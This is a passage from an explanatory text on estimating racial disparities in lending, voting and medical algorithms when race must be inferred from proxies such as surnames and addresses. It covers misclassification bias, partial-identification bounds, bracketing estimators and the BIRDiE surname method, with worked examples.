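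Party registration in North Carolina differs by race even among neighbours, just as approvals differ by group at the lender that looks only at group membership. People wrongly placed in a group therefore bias the estimate more than members left out of it. Thresholding came closer to the truth than weighting, as it does for that lender, but both estimates were far off.

McCartan and colleagues found that more accurate predictions of race only slightly improved estimates of party registration by race. Using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of voters whose most likely predicted race was correct from 76.2% to 79.6%.

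### Better predictions, worse gaps

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, tested whether a proxy should be chosen by how often it identifies people's race correctly. They used 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each loan, the borrower had reported a race and the records gave a personal name and a zip code. They calculated the share of each group that had borrowed from a fintech lender, meaning one of a list of mostly online lenders. By their counts, 8.8% of white borrowers had, compared with 26.5% of Hispanic, 30.2% of Asian and 37.5% of Black borrowers.

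They then hid the reported race and estimated the gaps with seven methods. The two simplest used the surname alone and the zip code alone. BISG used both, and its variant BIFSG added the first name. Zest Race Predictor is a machine-learning model trained on voter files, and NamePrism is a classifier originally built to guess nationality from names. These six methods labelled each borrower with their most likely race. The seventh, BIRDiE, is McCartan and colleagues' correction, which estimates gaps without labelling anyone. The table ranks the methods, with 1 as the best. The classification column combines how many members of each race a method found with how many of its labels were right.

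| Method | Classifying individuals | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap | Asian–white gap | Black–Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIFSG | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| BISG | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Zest Race Predictor | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Surname only | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Zip code only | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| NamePrism | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| BIRDiE | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

BIFSG was the best classifier, but it gave the least accurate estimates of two of these four gaps. The true Hispanic–white gap was 17.6 points. BIFSG overstated it by more than 40%, while NamePrism understated it by about 30%. Some estimates had the wrong sign. Black borrowers were 11 points more likely than Hispanic borrowers to use a fintech lender, but BIFSG estimated that Hispanic borrowers were more likely to use one. BISG, BIFSG and Zest Race Predictor all reversed the smaller gap between Hispanic and Asian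 borrowers.

NamePrism ranked first on the Black–Hispanic gap, but that is little reason to use it. It labelled only 3% of borrowers as Black when 24% were, so its estimate was probably accurate because its errors happened to cancel. BIRDiE did well on gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers but ranked fourth on all three gaps involving Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suspect that this is because Asian surnames also indicate country of origin, which may affect where people borrow.

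The sample is unusual because most owners in the program left the race question blank and the zip codes belong to businesses, not homes. The exact rankings may well differ elsewhere. But this one dataset produced overstatements, understatements and reversals, and the quality of the classifier did not predict which of these errors occurred.

### Do proxies always exaggerate, or always dilute?

People who work with proxies tend to have heard either that proxies exaggerate gaps between groups or that they dilute them. Each rule is true under conditions that an auditor often can't check. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites mortgage studies from 2014 and 2018 that found BISG exaggerated gaps, and industry critics of the Ally case also pointed to this finding. Proxies can dilute gaps because mixing up two groups makes them look alike.

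The conditions for dilution are easy to state. Chasalow and colleagues consider people in a single area, give each person the label of their likeliest group, and assume that once race is known a person's name carries no further information about the outcome. Then

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of those labelled a who belong to b − share of those labelled b who belong to a)

The estimate is closer to zero than the true gap unless the labels are perfect or the true gap is zero. The lender that looks only at group membership meets the same kind of condition, with neighbourhood in place of name. In each neighbourhood 30% of the labels are wrong, so a true gap of 40 points gives an estimate of 40 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 16 points.

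The argument fails when the proxy is itself correlated with the outcome, as an address is when rich and poor neighbourhoods have different approval rates. Xin and colleagues separated this effect from that of wrong labels using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of that age and sex in that zip code, and predicted race with BIFSG. They then calculated the premium gaps between racial groups in three ways. The first used these premiums and the race voters had reported. The second grouped voters by predicted race, but replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race. This removed every other influence on price, so any change in the gaps came from wrong labels alone. The third used the original premiums and predicted race, as an auditor would.

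| Extra premium compared with white voters, per month | Reported race | Wrong labels alone | Predicted race, real premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Wrong labels alone made every gap look too small. With real premiums, the Black–white gap was overestimated by 29%, while the other two were still underestimated. BIFSG's errors were systematic, with less accurate counts in zip codes whose racial mix differed more from the state's, and the remaining errors were correlated with premium differences that reported race did not explain.

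Errors of this kind are common because income affects both who gets misclassified and what happens to them. Dasanaike and Imai found that, among voters whose surnames were missing from the census table, BISG predicted race worst for white voters in the poorest tracts and for Black voters in the wealthiest. If a lender's applicants follow the same pattern, the Black applicants BISG fails to identify will tend to be better off than those it identifies. Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the problem to the generic estimate BISG uses for unlisted surnames, so better name models should reduce it.

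A lender's response to the audit could also bias the estimate. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied about 12,000 small-business owners who applied through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The applicants' race was not recorded, so they compared BISG with a measure drawn from LinkedIn photographs. Among Paycheck Protection Program borrowers who had reported their race, the photograph-based measure of whether a borrower was Black had a correlation of 0.87 with the reports, against 0.52 for BISG. On Lendio, the approval rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for non-Black applicants than for Black applicants when race was inferred from photographs, but only 1.3 points higher when it was inferred using BISG.

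In Greenwald and colleagues' model, lenders cause part of this difference. A lender that knows the regulator uses BISG can narrow the measured gap by approving more people with high BISG probabilities of being Black, whether or not they are Black. The true gap then narrows by less than the measured one. The Lendio figures are consistent with this model but also with ordinary misclassification, and comparing approval rates cannot distinguish the two.

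This gives the auditor no general rule about proxies, but they can sometimes defend a claim about one lender, for example that it approves white applicants more often than Black applicants who share a surname and an address. If that holds across the loan book and the probabilities are right, the true white–Black gap is at least as large as the weighted estimate. The evidence for the claim has to come from outside the loan file. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the lender in the two-neighbourhood town favours group a within each neighbourhood would report a gap of at least 18.4 points when the true gap is 10.

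## The range of answers the data allow

Any single estimate of the gap depends on an assumption about people who share a proxy value, and the auditor may have no good evidence for that assumption. Even without it, the file and the census rule out some gaps. In the high-income neighbourhood of the example town, the lender approved 73 of 100 applicants, of whom 70 belong to group a and 30 to group b. At most 30 approvals could have gone to group b, so between 43 and 70 went to group a. In the low-income neighbourhood, the lender approved 27 people and group a has 30 members, so between 0 and 27 of the approvals went to group a. Across the town, between 43 and 97 of group a's 100 members got loans.

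Group b received the rest of the lender's 100 approvals, so the gap could be anywhere from −14 percentage points (43 approvals for group a and 57 for group b) to +94 (97 for group a and 3 for group b). This range includes both the true gap of 10 points and the rival lender's gap of zero. The auditor cannot tell from the data which group the lender approves more often.

Economists call this approach partial identification. The identified set contains every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Here it runs from −14 to +94 points. Its limits are called sharp bounds if tightening them would require more data or another assumption.

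### Where the method comes from

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how racial groups vote. Election officials publish the votes in each precinct and the census gives the precinct's racial mix, but the secret ballot hides how the members of each group voted. Inferring individual behaviour from such totals is called ecological inference. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, explain why collecting data from more precincts doesn't solve the problem. With two groups, each new precinct adds one equation, for its vote total, and two unknowns, the rates at which the groups there voted for a candidate.

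In 1953 Duncan and Davis showed that the totals can still be informative. Their example, which Cho and Manski reproduce, concerns 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. Even if every nonwhite woman was a domestic servant, at least 6,073 white women must have been too. There were 382,252 white women, so between 1.6% and 8.8% of them worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women the same totals allow anything from 0% to 100%. Totals often narrow the range a good deal for a large group but not at all for a small one, which is usually the group auditors care about.

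*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces other, older kinds of bounds to work in 1921 and 1934 on regressions with badly measured variables. Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951 worked out how strongly two quantities can be related, given only the distribution of each. But most researchers wanted a single number, and bounds became a research programme in economics only when Charles Manski took them up in 1989. An analyst in this tradition first reports what the data imply with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the answer. Narrowing the range to a single value is welcome but isn't the aim.

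Two later results connect this programme to hidden groups. Horowitz and Manski (1995) studied data in which some records are wrong and nobody knows which. They showed that an analyst can still bound the average that correct data would have given, provided the probability of an error is less than 1. In *Regressions, Short and Long* (2000, journal version 2002), Cross and Manski treated ecological inference as a version of this problem. An auditor interested in one group can treat everyone else in the neighbourhood as wrong records, and the census gives the share of such records.

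This reasoning also covers outcomes other than yes or no. In an invented example, ten borrowers from one area pay mark-ups of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2 percentage points on their car loans, and four of the ten belong to group b. Group b's average mark-up is 0.25 points if its members paid the four smallest amounts and 1.75 points if they paid the four largest, so the true average lies between these values. For yes-or-no outcomes, the calculation reduces to Duncan and Davis's.

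### The bounds within a proxy value

Kallus and colleagues applied these ideas to fairness audits, where behaviour and group are in separate datasets. At any one proxy value z, the auditor knows the share of people in group a and the share approved, but not the share who are both. The Fréchet bounds limit that third share:

max(0, P(A = a | z) + P(Y = 1 | z) − 1) ≤ P(A = a, Y = 1 | z) ≤ min(P(A = a | z), P(Y = 1 | z))

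The upper limit holds because approved members of group a can't outnumber either the members of group a or the approved applicants. The lower limit is above zero when the two shares add up to more than 1, because the two groups must then overlap by at least the excess. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70% belong to group a and 73% got loans, so at least 43% are in both.

| | High-income neighbourhood | Low-income neighbourhood | Average |
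|---|---|---|---|
| Share in group a | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share approved | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Lowest possible share in group a and approved | 0.43 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Highest possible share in group a and approved | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.485 |

The auditor averages each limit over the neighbourhoods, weighting by the number of applicants, and divides the result by group a's share of the whole town. This gives 0.215 / 0.5 = 43% and 0.485 / 0.5 = 97%, as before. The same steps for group b give 3% and 57%.

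To bound the gap, Kallus and colleagues subtract group b's highest rate from group a's lowest, and group b's lowest from group a's highest. Subtracting limits this way can give too wide a range if the two extremes can't occur together. Here they can, because every approval that doesn't go to group a goes to group b. Kallus and colleagues prove that the range is sharp for any two groups.

An auditor who knew only that the lender approved 100 of 200 applicants, and that half of all applicants were from group a, could not exclude any gap from −100 to +100 points. Using addresses to split the applicants by neighbourhood narrowed the range from 200 points to 108.

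### When the range shrinks to a point

At each proxy value, the distance between the two Fréchet limits equals the smallest of four shares: people in group a, people outside it, people approved and people rejected. It follows that

width of the range for the gap = (average of the smallest share) / (P(A = a) × P(A = b))

In both of the town's neighbourhoods, the smallest share is 0.27. This is the share rejected in one neighbourhood and the share approved in the other. Dividing 0.27 by 0.25 gives 1.08, or 108 points.

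The width is zero only if, at every proxy value, one of the four shares is zero, meaning that people with that value all belong to the same group or all get the same decision. Kallus and colleagues prove that the data alone determine the gap in this case and no other. The lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one meets this condition, so its gap must be exactly 40 points. Thresholding gave 100 points, which the auditor's own data rule out.

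The weighted estimate never has this problem if the auditor uses the same probabilities for both calculations. It assumes that group and approval are unrelated within each neighbourhood, which is always one of the possibilities in the range. The assumption therefore reduces the range to a single point, 18.4 in the town. Molinari calls this assumption strong and untestable, and researchers who merge datasets by matching similar records also make it, often without stating it.

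An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Suppose the neighbourhoods were 95–5 and 5–95 instead of 70–30 and 30–70, with the same approval rates of 73% and 27%. The smallest share in each neighbourhood would be 0.05, and the gap would lie between 36 and 56 points. The auditor would know which group did better and roughly by how much.

Rare outcomes also narrow the range, but small groups can widen it again. If a lender rejects 2% of its applicants and the two groups are the same size, the range for the gap in rejection rates is at most 0.02 / 0.25 = 8 percentage points wide. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, the range can be 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.95) = 42 points wide, because that group could account for all the rejections.

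### Gaps in error rates

Kallus and colleagues bound the gap among only the applicants who would have repaid by assuming that the dataset with the decisions also shows which applicants those are. Lenders seldom know whether applicants they rejected would have repaid, but the assumption is more realistic in some medical settings. Doctors prescribing the blood thinner warfarin, for instance, adjust each patient's dose over several weeks until they find the right one, so an auditor can check an algorithm's advice for every patient.

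In an invented example, 100 patients share a genetic profile, and 90 of them belong to group a. Of the 100, 50 need a high dose, and the algorithm recommends one for 40 of those 50. The auditor wants to know how often the algorithm recommends a high dose to group a patients who need one, but doesn't know how many such patients there are, so the denominator is now uncertain as well as the numerator.

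Only 10 patients belong to group b, so group a includes at least 30 of the 40 patients the algorithm found and between 0 and 10 of those it missed. Group a's rate is lowest, at 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%, when all 10 members of group b are among the patients found. It is highest, at 40 / (40 + 0) = 100%, when they are all among those missed. Group b's rate is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, so the gap lies between −25 and +100 points. With several genetic profiles, the auditor adds up the limits on each count over all the profiles before dividing. Kallus and colleagues prove that these limits are sharp too.

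### Several groups and similar proxies

With three or more groups, the auditor can calculate a range for each gap separately, but the value of one gap limits the values the others can take. Suppose 50 white, 25 Black and 25 Asian people apply for loans and the lender approves 50 of the 100. The white–Black gap and the white–Asian gap could each be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. But a white–Black gap of +100 means all 50 approvals went to white applicants, so the white–Asian gap must also be +100, which a chart of the two separate ranges would not show.

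Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate a region containing every combination of gaps that can occur together. For approval rates, they choose a weighted sum of the gaps and find its largest possible value by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. They repeat this with many weights to trace the region's outline. Error rates are harder because the region can have dents, which the method fills in. The result contains every possible combination but also some impossible ones. Molinari calls such a set an outer region. An auditor may still be able to answer their question with it if, for example, all of it lies on one side of zero.

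The same calculation can include a smoothness assumption. If the proxy is income, one might expect approved applicants who earn $50,000 to have nearly the same racial mix as approved applicants who earn $51,000. Formally, for any two proxy values z and z′,

|P(A = a | Y = y, z) − P(A = a | Y = y, z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

where d is a distance that the auditor chooses. A small d rules out lenders that favour one group at one income and another group at almost the same income. The two datasets cannot confirm the assumption, though they can refute a version that is too strict, since no possible lender would then fit the data.

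A related approach lets a group's behaviour vary linearly with the local population mix. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* to improve on Duncan and Davis's bounds, and studied the results on 8,430 datasets with known answers.

### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on two datasets that recorded race, so they could compare each range with the truth. The first was a random sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, made by white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They hid each applicant's race and used the full set of applications in place of the census. The proxies were county, income or both. Again there were no surnames, so this did not test BISG.

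The first comparison was between each group's approval rate and that of the other two groups combined. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none excluded zero. County was more informative about race than income was, and adding income to county barely helped. None of the proxies predicted approvals well.

Assuming smoothness narrowed the region based on income alone. The narrower region implied that white applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants, or about the same rate. The size of any white–Black gap remained unclear, as did the direction of the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. Kallus and colleagues had made the smoothness assumption as strict as the data allowed, and a lender's lawyer could reasonably ask what justifies making it that strict.

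The second study covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients who took warfarin. The right dose varies widely between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. Kallus and colleagues built a simple algorithm to predict whether a patient needs more than 35 milligrams a week. They asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients of each race who needed one, using variants of two genes, current medications or both as proxies for race.

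The ranges were more informative here. With genes as the only proxy, they showed that the algorithm found a smaller share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose than of the other patients who did. With medications added, they also showed, at 95% confidence, that it found a larger share of the Black patients who needed a high dose than of the others who did. Even with both proxies, the direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear.

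The difference between the two studies fits the width formula. The genes are related both to race and to the dose a patient needs, so patients with the same variants often belong to one group or get the same recommendation. County and income don't predict either race or the outcome well. A surname and address together usually predict race better than an address alone, so BISG should give narrower ranges than county alone, but this study doesn't show how much narrower.

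### Adding sampling error

When the auditor has only a sample, the limits of a range are estimates, so the auditor also has to allow for sampling error.

Suppose the town's lender had 10,000 applicants in each neighbourhood, with the same rates, and the auditor knew the group shares exactly. Each limit of the range would then have a standard error of about 0.63 points. The simple 95% confidence interval extends both limits by 1.96 standard errors, to −15.2 and +95.2. It covers the whole identified set in at least 95% of samples.

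Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that an analyst may only want to cover the true value rather than the whole range. When the range is wide, the true gap can be close to only one of its limits. If it is near the bottom, the interval can realistically miss it only by starting too high, because the top is far away. The auditor can therefore allow the full 5% chance of error at each end, so the interval extends only 1.645 standard errors beyond each estimated limit, from −15.0 to +95.0.

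This shortcut fails when the range is very narrow, because the interval can then miss the true value on either side. Its coverage falls towards 90%, and it can be shorter than the ordinary interval for a gap that the data determine completely. Imbens and Manski correct this by choosing the number of standard errors, C, so that

Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the width is zero, C is 1.96, and if the width is large, C is 1.645. The change between them is quick. For a range just one standard error wide, C is already about 1.68. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that the general version of this result had a hidden assumption, roughly that the analyst can estimate the width of a narrow range very precisely. He proposed an alternative interval.

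An interval that covers the whole set covers the true value at least as often, so it is the cautious choice, and Kallus and colleagues use it. When the range is 108 points wide, choosing it over an interval meant to cover only the true value makes little difference.

The limits are harder to estimate with realistic proxies. An auditor can count approvals in two neighbourhoods, but most combinations of surname and address occur once or not at all, so the auditor needs models to predict approval and group membership from the proxy. Flexible machine-learning models often need a lot of data to become accurate, and putting their predictions directly into the Fréchet formula would carry their errors into the range.

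Kallus and colleagues therefore use a debiased estimator, which corrects the predictions against the recorded data. Suppose a model predicts that the lender approves 76% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, but the true figure is 73%. The formula gives a lower limit of 0.70 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.46. The estimator subtracts each applicant's predicted probability of approval from the actual decision, averages the differences to get −0.03, and adds this to the limit, giving the correct value of 0.43. It corrects the group predictions in the same way, using the dataset that records group. Models tend to fit their training data too closely, which would hide the errors, so Kallus and colleagues train each model on one part of the data and calculate the corrections on another.

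As the samples grow, the limits become as precise as if the auditor had known the true probabilities, provided that the models improve at at least a modest rate and few people have proxy values near the point where the formula switches from one expression to another. Standard errors are unreliable near such a switch. In the example town's low-income neighbourhood, the upper limit is the smaller of group a's share, 30%, and the approval rate, 27%. With only 100 applicants, another sample could easily have had 31 approvals, and the limit would then have been group a's share instead.

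### Are ranges this wide any use?

An examiner can't use a range from −14 to +94 points to decide whether to open an investigation. The upper end also requires a lender that few people would find plausible. In the high-income neighbourhood, this lender approves all 70 members of group a and 3 of the 30 members of group b. In the low-income neighbourhood, it gives all 27 loans to group a, although 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group b. And because the range includes zero, a lender that discriminates could cite it as a defence. Kallus and colleagues concluded that the mortgage data made it "nearly impossible" to draw reliable conclusions about the gaps.

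They reply that "large sets are not meaningless" because they show the auditor when the data are too weak to draw conclusions from. An auditor who reports 18.4 points instead has learned nothing more about the lender. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption behind weighting. Cho and Manski add that researchers who disagree about assumptions can still agree on the bounds, and can then see how much of a precise estimate depends on its assumptions. A range that includes zero is not evidence of equal treatment, because the method gives no reason to favour zero over 40.

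The same method can settle one question and leave a similar one open. Cross and Manski asked how the 1996 US presidential election would have turned out if the population had had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. They assumed that each group in each state would have voted as it did in 1996, but they did not know how it had voted. The Democrats won 379 electoral votes that year, and a candidate needed 270. Cho and Manski report that with the population forecast for 2004, the Democrats would have won between 302 and 477, so they would still have won the election. With the 2020 forecast, the range was 51 to 538, so either party could have won. The 2020 forecast was further from the 1996 population, so the result depended more on the unknown group votes.

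The objection is right that a range alone will often be too wide for a decision. That is a reason to look for a better proxy, record group membership for some cases or state an assumption openly. Going back to a single estimate does none of these. Cho and Manski recommend adding assumptions one at a time, beginning with the most plausible. In the town, for example, suppose the auditor could show that the two groups' approval rates never differ by more than 20 points within any neighbourhood. The gap would then lie between 1.6 and 35.2 points, and the auditor could say that group a does better overall.

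## What narrows the range

The 20-point limit that narrowed the town's range needs evidence that the loan file and the census don't contain. A labelled sample, a subset of applicants whose group the auditor knows, can provide some. Even a small sample can show whether an estimate is too high or too low. Auditors without labels can sometimes use surnames instead. If surnames are related to group membership but have no separate connection with the lender's decisions, auditors can calculate the gap between groups from differences in approval rates between surnames, and the range shrinks to a single number.

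### An estimate on each side of the truth

The method for labelled samples pairs the weighted estimator with the linear estimator, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to behaviour against proxy probability. In the town, the approval rate rises from 27% to 73% as the probability of belonging to group a rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the slope is 0.46 / 0.4 = 1.15. Extending the line to places where everyone belongs to group a or everyone belongs to group b gives an estimated gap of 115 percentage points, which is impossible because two approval rates can differ by at most 100 points.

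Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, work out how far each estimator ends up from the true gap as the number of cases grows. Their result generalises one from a study of tax audits. Write p for the proxy probability, and count A as 1 for group a and 0 for group b. Then

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, A | p)] / Var(A)

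linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, p | A)] / Var(p)

where Var is the variance. The covariance in the top formula compares people with the same proxy probability, and it is positive if the lender approves group a more often among them. The one in the bottom formula compares members of the same group, and it is positive if those with higher proxy probabilities get more approvals. These can be called the same-proxy and same-group covariances. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the two estimates change places.

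The top formula restates the bias that Chen and colleagues found in weighting. The bottom one comes from splitting the covariance between Y and p into a part between groups and a part within them. In the town, the average proxy probability is 0.58 for members of group a and 0.42 for members of group b. This difference of 0.16 always equals Var(p) / Var(A), here 0.04 / 0.25. The between-group part is therefore the true gap times Var(p), and dividing it by Var(p) gives the true gap. The within-group part, divided by Var(p), is the error. In both groups, the approval rate is 50 points higher for people from the high-income neighbourhood than for people from the low-income one, which makes the within-group covariance 0.042. Dividing by 0.04 gives an error of 105 points, the difference between the estimated gap of 115 points and the true gap of 10.

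The two estimates do not bracket the true gap for this lender. Its same-proxy covariance is −0.021, because it favours group b within each neighbourhood, while its same-group covariance is positive. Both estimates, 18.4 and 115, are above the true gap of 10.

If we swap the two groups' approval rates within each neighbourhood, the lender approves 80% of group a and 70% of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the low-income one. Both covariances are then positive. The true gap becomes 30 points, which lies between the estimates of 21.6 and 135.

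| Lender | Same-proxy covariance | Same-group covariance | Weighted | True gap | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | negative | positive | 18.4 | 10 | 115 |
| Rates swapped within each neighbourhood | positive | positive | 21.6 | 30 | 135 |
| Looks only at group membership | positive | zero | 6.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody else | zero | positive | 40 | 40 | 250 |

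An upper limit of 135 is uninformative, since a gap cannot exceed 100. But the auditor can still use the bounds from the previous section, which run from −6 to 86 for the lender with swapped rates. Combining these with the lower limit of 21.6 leaves a range of 21.6 to 86.

Opposite signs can also narrow the range. An auditor who knew that the running example's same-proxy covariance was negative would know that 18.4 was too high. That would lower the top of the range from 94 to 18.4, but the bottom would stay at −14, so the auditor still couldn't say which group does better.

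The weighted estimate always equals the linear estimate multiplied by Var(p) / Var(A), which is 0.16 in the town. Both estimates are therefore on the same side of zero, so an auditor who knows that the signs agree also knows the direction of the gap. It also follows that the bracket is tight only if the proxy is good. If the neighbourhoods were split 95–5 and 5–95, the weighted estimate would be 81% of the linear one.

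The auditor can't tell from the loan file whether the bracket works, because a second estimate calculated from the same data adds no information. One of the invented lenders from earlier, which favours group a within each neighbourhood, has the same neighbourhood totals as the running example and a true gap of 30. Its estimates are also 18.4 and 115, but this time the true gap is between them. The auditor needs labels to tell these lenders apart.

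### A test on voters in six states

Elzayn and colleagues tried the method on voter records from six southern states where voters report their race. In each state, they trained a simple model to predict who would vote in the 2016 election. They then measured the differences between Black voters and everyone else in the share predicted to vote and in two error rates. They drew 150,000 voters per state and kept the recorded race of only 1,500 (1%). They checked the signs of the covariances on those 1,500, then used names and addresses to calculate both estimates for all 150,000.

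Allowing for sampling error, the bounds contained the true gap every time, and they almost always showed which group had the higher rate. They were on average 3.8 times tighter, and up to 5.5 times tighter, than bounds from Kallus and colleagues' method. The older method's bounds consistently ran from −50 to +50 points, so they never showed the gap's direction.

The comparison is not quite even, because Kallus and colleagues' method doesn't use any cases in which both race and outcome are known. A harder test would be to compare the new bounds with an estimate from the 1,500 labelled voters alone. If a quarter of those voters were Black, comparing the shares predicted to vote would give a 95% margin of error of at most 6 points either way. The new bounds were about 26 points wide, which is 3.8 times tighter than 100 points. An auditor with a random labelled sample of that size may therefore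 do better to ignore the proxy and compare the groups directly.

The bracket is more useful when the labelled sample is not random. A direct count is right only if the gap in the sample equals the gap in the whole file. The bracket requires only that each of the two signs be the same in the sample as in the whole file, which is easier to believe.

### Whether the signs carry over

In the voter test, Elzayn and colleagues chose the labelled voters at random, so the signs were bound to carry over, apart from sampling error. In practice, labels tend to come from voluntary surveys or from matches with other government records. Elzayn and colleagues mention both sources, and neither produces a random sample.

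Each covariance is an average over many kinds of people, so a different mix of people can change its sign. Suppose a lender favours group a by 10 points in a town's high-income neighbourhood and group b by 20 points in its low-income one. The same-proxy covariances are 0.021 and −0.042, which average −0.0105 over the town. If 80% of the labelled applicants come from the high-income neighbourhood, the average in the sample is 0.8 × 0.021 − 0.2 × 0.042 = +0.0084. The auditor would conclude that weighting understates the gap when it overstates it.

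Reweighting the sample to match the file's mix of neighbourhoods would fix this example. It wouldn't help if people who disclose their race differ from their neighbours who don't, for example because they are more confident of getting the loan. An auditor can look for problems by calculating the covariances separately for different neighbourhoods, income bands and types of loan. If the sign is the same in every group, it probably holds for the unlabelled applicants too. If it varies, the auditor shouldn't rely on the average. Labels collected only from people who received loans are no use for studying approvals, because everyone in the sample has the same outcome.

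The sample also has to be large enough to determine the sign. With 100 labelled applicants from the town, the standard error of the estimated same-proxy covariance (−0.021) would be about 0.019, so a positive estimate would not be surprising. With 1,500 applicants, the standard error would fall to about 0.005.

Both formulas also assume that the proxy probabilities are calibrated, and a labelled sample can help with this too. Elzayn and colleagues suggest fitting a line that predicts actual membership from the stated probability, then using the line's predictions in place of the original probabilities. Their own probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated and the bounds still held, but they warn that larger errors could make the method fail. For a gap among a subset of people, such as applicants who would have repaid, the probabilities have to be calibrated for that subset, which is harder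 to achieve.

A company building its own model can also train it to meet the sign conditions. Elzayn and colleagues add both conditions to the training process, check them against the labelled cases, and cap the linear estimate. When the conditions hold, the cap also limits the true gap. They tested this on Florida voters with four caps for each of three kinds of gap. The trained models stayed within the cap on new data in all 12 cases, while models trained to equalise outcomes on the labelled voters alone never did.

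### Solving for the gap with surnames

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a method designed by McCartan and colleagues, needs no labelled sample. It came closest to the true Black–white gap in the study of Paycheck Protection loans. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname in the same area, whereas BIRDiE assumes that surname makes no difference among people of the same race in the same area. In a study of party registration, BIRDiE would assume that white voters named Smith are as likely to be Democrats as white voters named Thomas who live nearby. Race can still affect the outcome in any way. Surname therefore serves as what economists call an instrument.

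Suppose that everyone in the town's high-income neighbourhood has one of two equally common surnames. Group a makes up 90% of the people with one name and 50% of the people with the other. The lender approves 71% of applicants with the first name and 75% of those with the second. Let x be group a's approval rate in this neighbourhood and y group b's. If surname makes no difference within a group, then

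0.9x + 0.1y = 0.71

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.75

The lower equation gives x + y = 1.5. Substituting this into the upper equation gives x = 70% and y = 80%, the true rates.

The same calculation works for the low-income neighbourhood. If its two surnames are 50% and 10% group a, the lender's approval rates for them are 25% and 29%, which gives rates of 20% for group a and 30% for group b. Weighting each neighbourhood by the share of the group that lives there gives 55% for group a and 45% for group b, the true gap of 10 points. In the high-income neighbourhood, the rival lender with a gap of zero approves 48 of 70 members of group a (68.6%) and 25 of 30 members of group b (83.3%). If surname makes no difference within each group there either, the rival approves about 70% of applicants with the first surname (0.9 × 68.6 + 0.1 × 83.3) and 76% with the second, against 71% and 75% at the original lender,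 so an auditor with surnames as well as addresses can tell the two lenders apart.

This calculation applies the linear estimator to one neighbourhood at a time. Raising the proxy probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the approval rate by 4 points, so the estimated difference between the groups is −4 / 0.4 = −10 points. Across the whole town, the linear estimator could not separate group membership from income, because group a's members mostly live in the richer neighbourhood. Comparing surnames within a neighbourhood removes the income difference between neighbourhoods.

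However, the answer depends on small differences in approval rates between surnames. With 50 applicants per name, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, and dividing by 0.4 raises this to 22 points. With 5,000 applicants per name, the standard error after division is 2.2 points. The division also magnifies differences unrelated to group. If people with the second name have an approval rate 1 point higher for some other reason, the estimated gap in that neighbourhood moves by 2.5 points.

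McCartan and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least as many surnames as groups, and that the surnames' racial mixes must differ enough for each group to be told apart from the rest. In practice there are thousands of surnames and about six groups, so the auditor has far more equations than unknowns and can use the extra ones as a partial check. If 70% of the people with a third surname in the high-income neighbourhood were in group a, their approval rate should be 73%. If it were 80% in a very large sample, no values of x and y would fit all three surnames, and the auditor would know that the assumption or the probabilities were wrong.

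Solving the equations by ordinary regression can produce approval rates below 0% or above 100%, so BIRDiE uses a statistical model that keeps every rate within those limits. The analyst can give each area its own rates or let the estimates for areas with little data draw on data from the others. The software estimates each group's rates from BISG's probabilities, uses those rates to revise each person's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. In the high-income neighbourhood, the probability that a rejected applicant with the first surname belongs to group a rises from 90% to 93%, because the lender rejects group a more often there. Weighting by the revised probabilities gives the right answer because they take the outcome into account.

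### North Carolina, with the answer known

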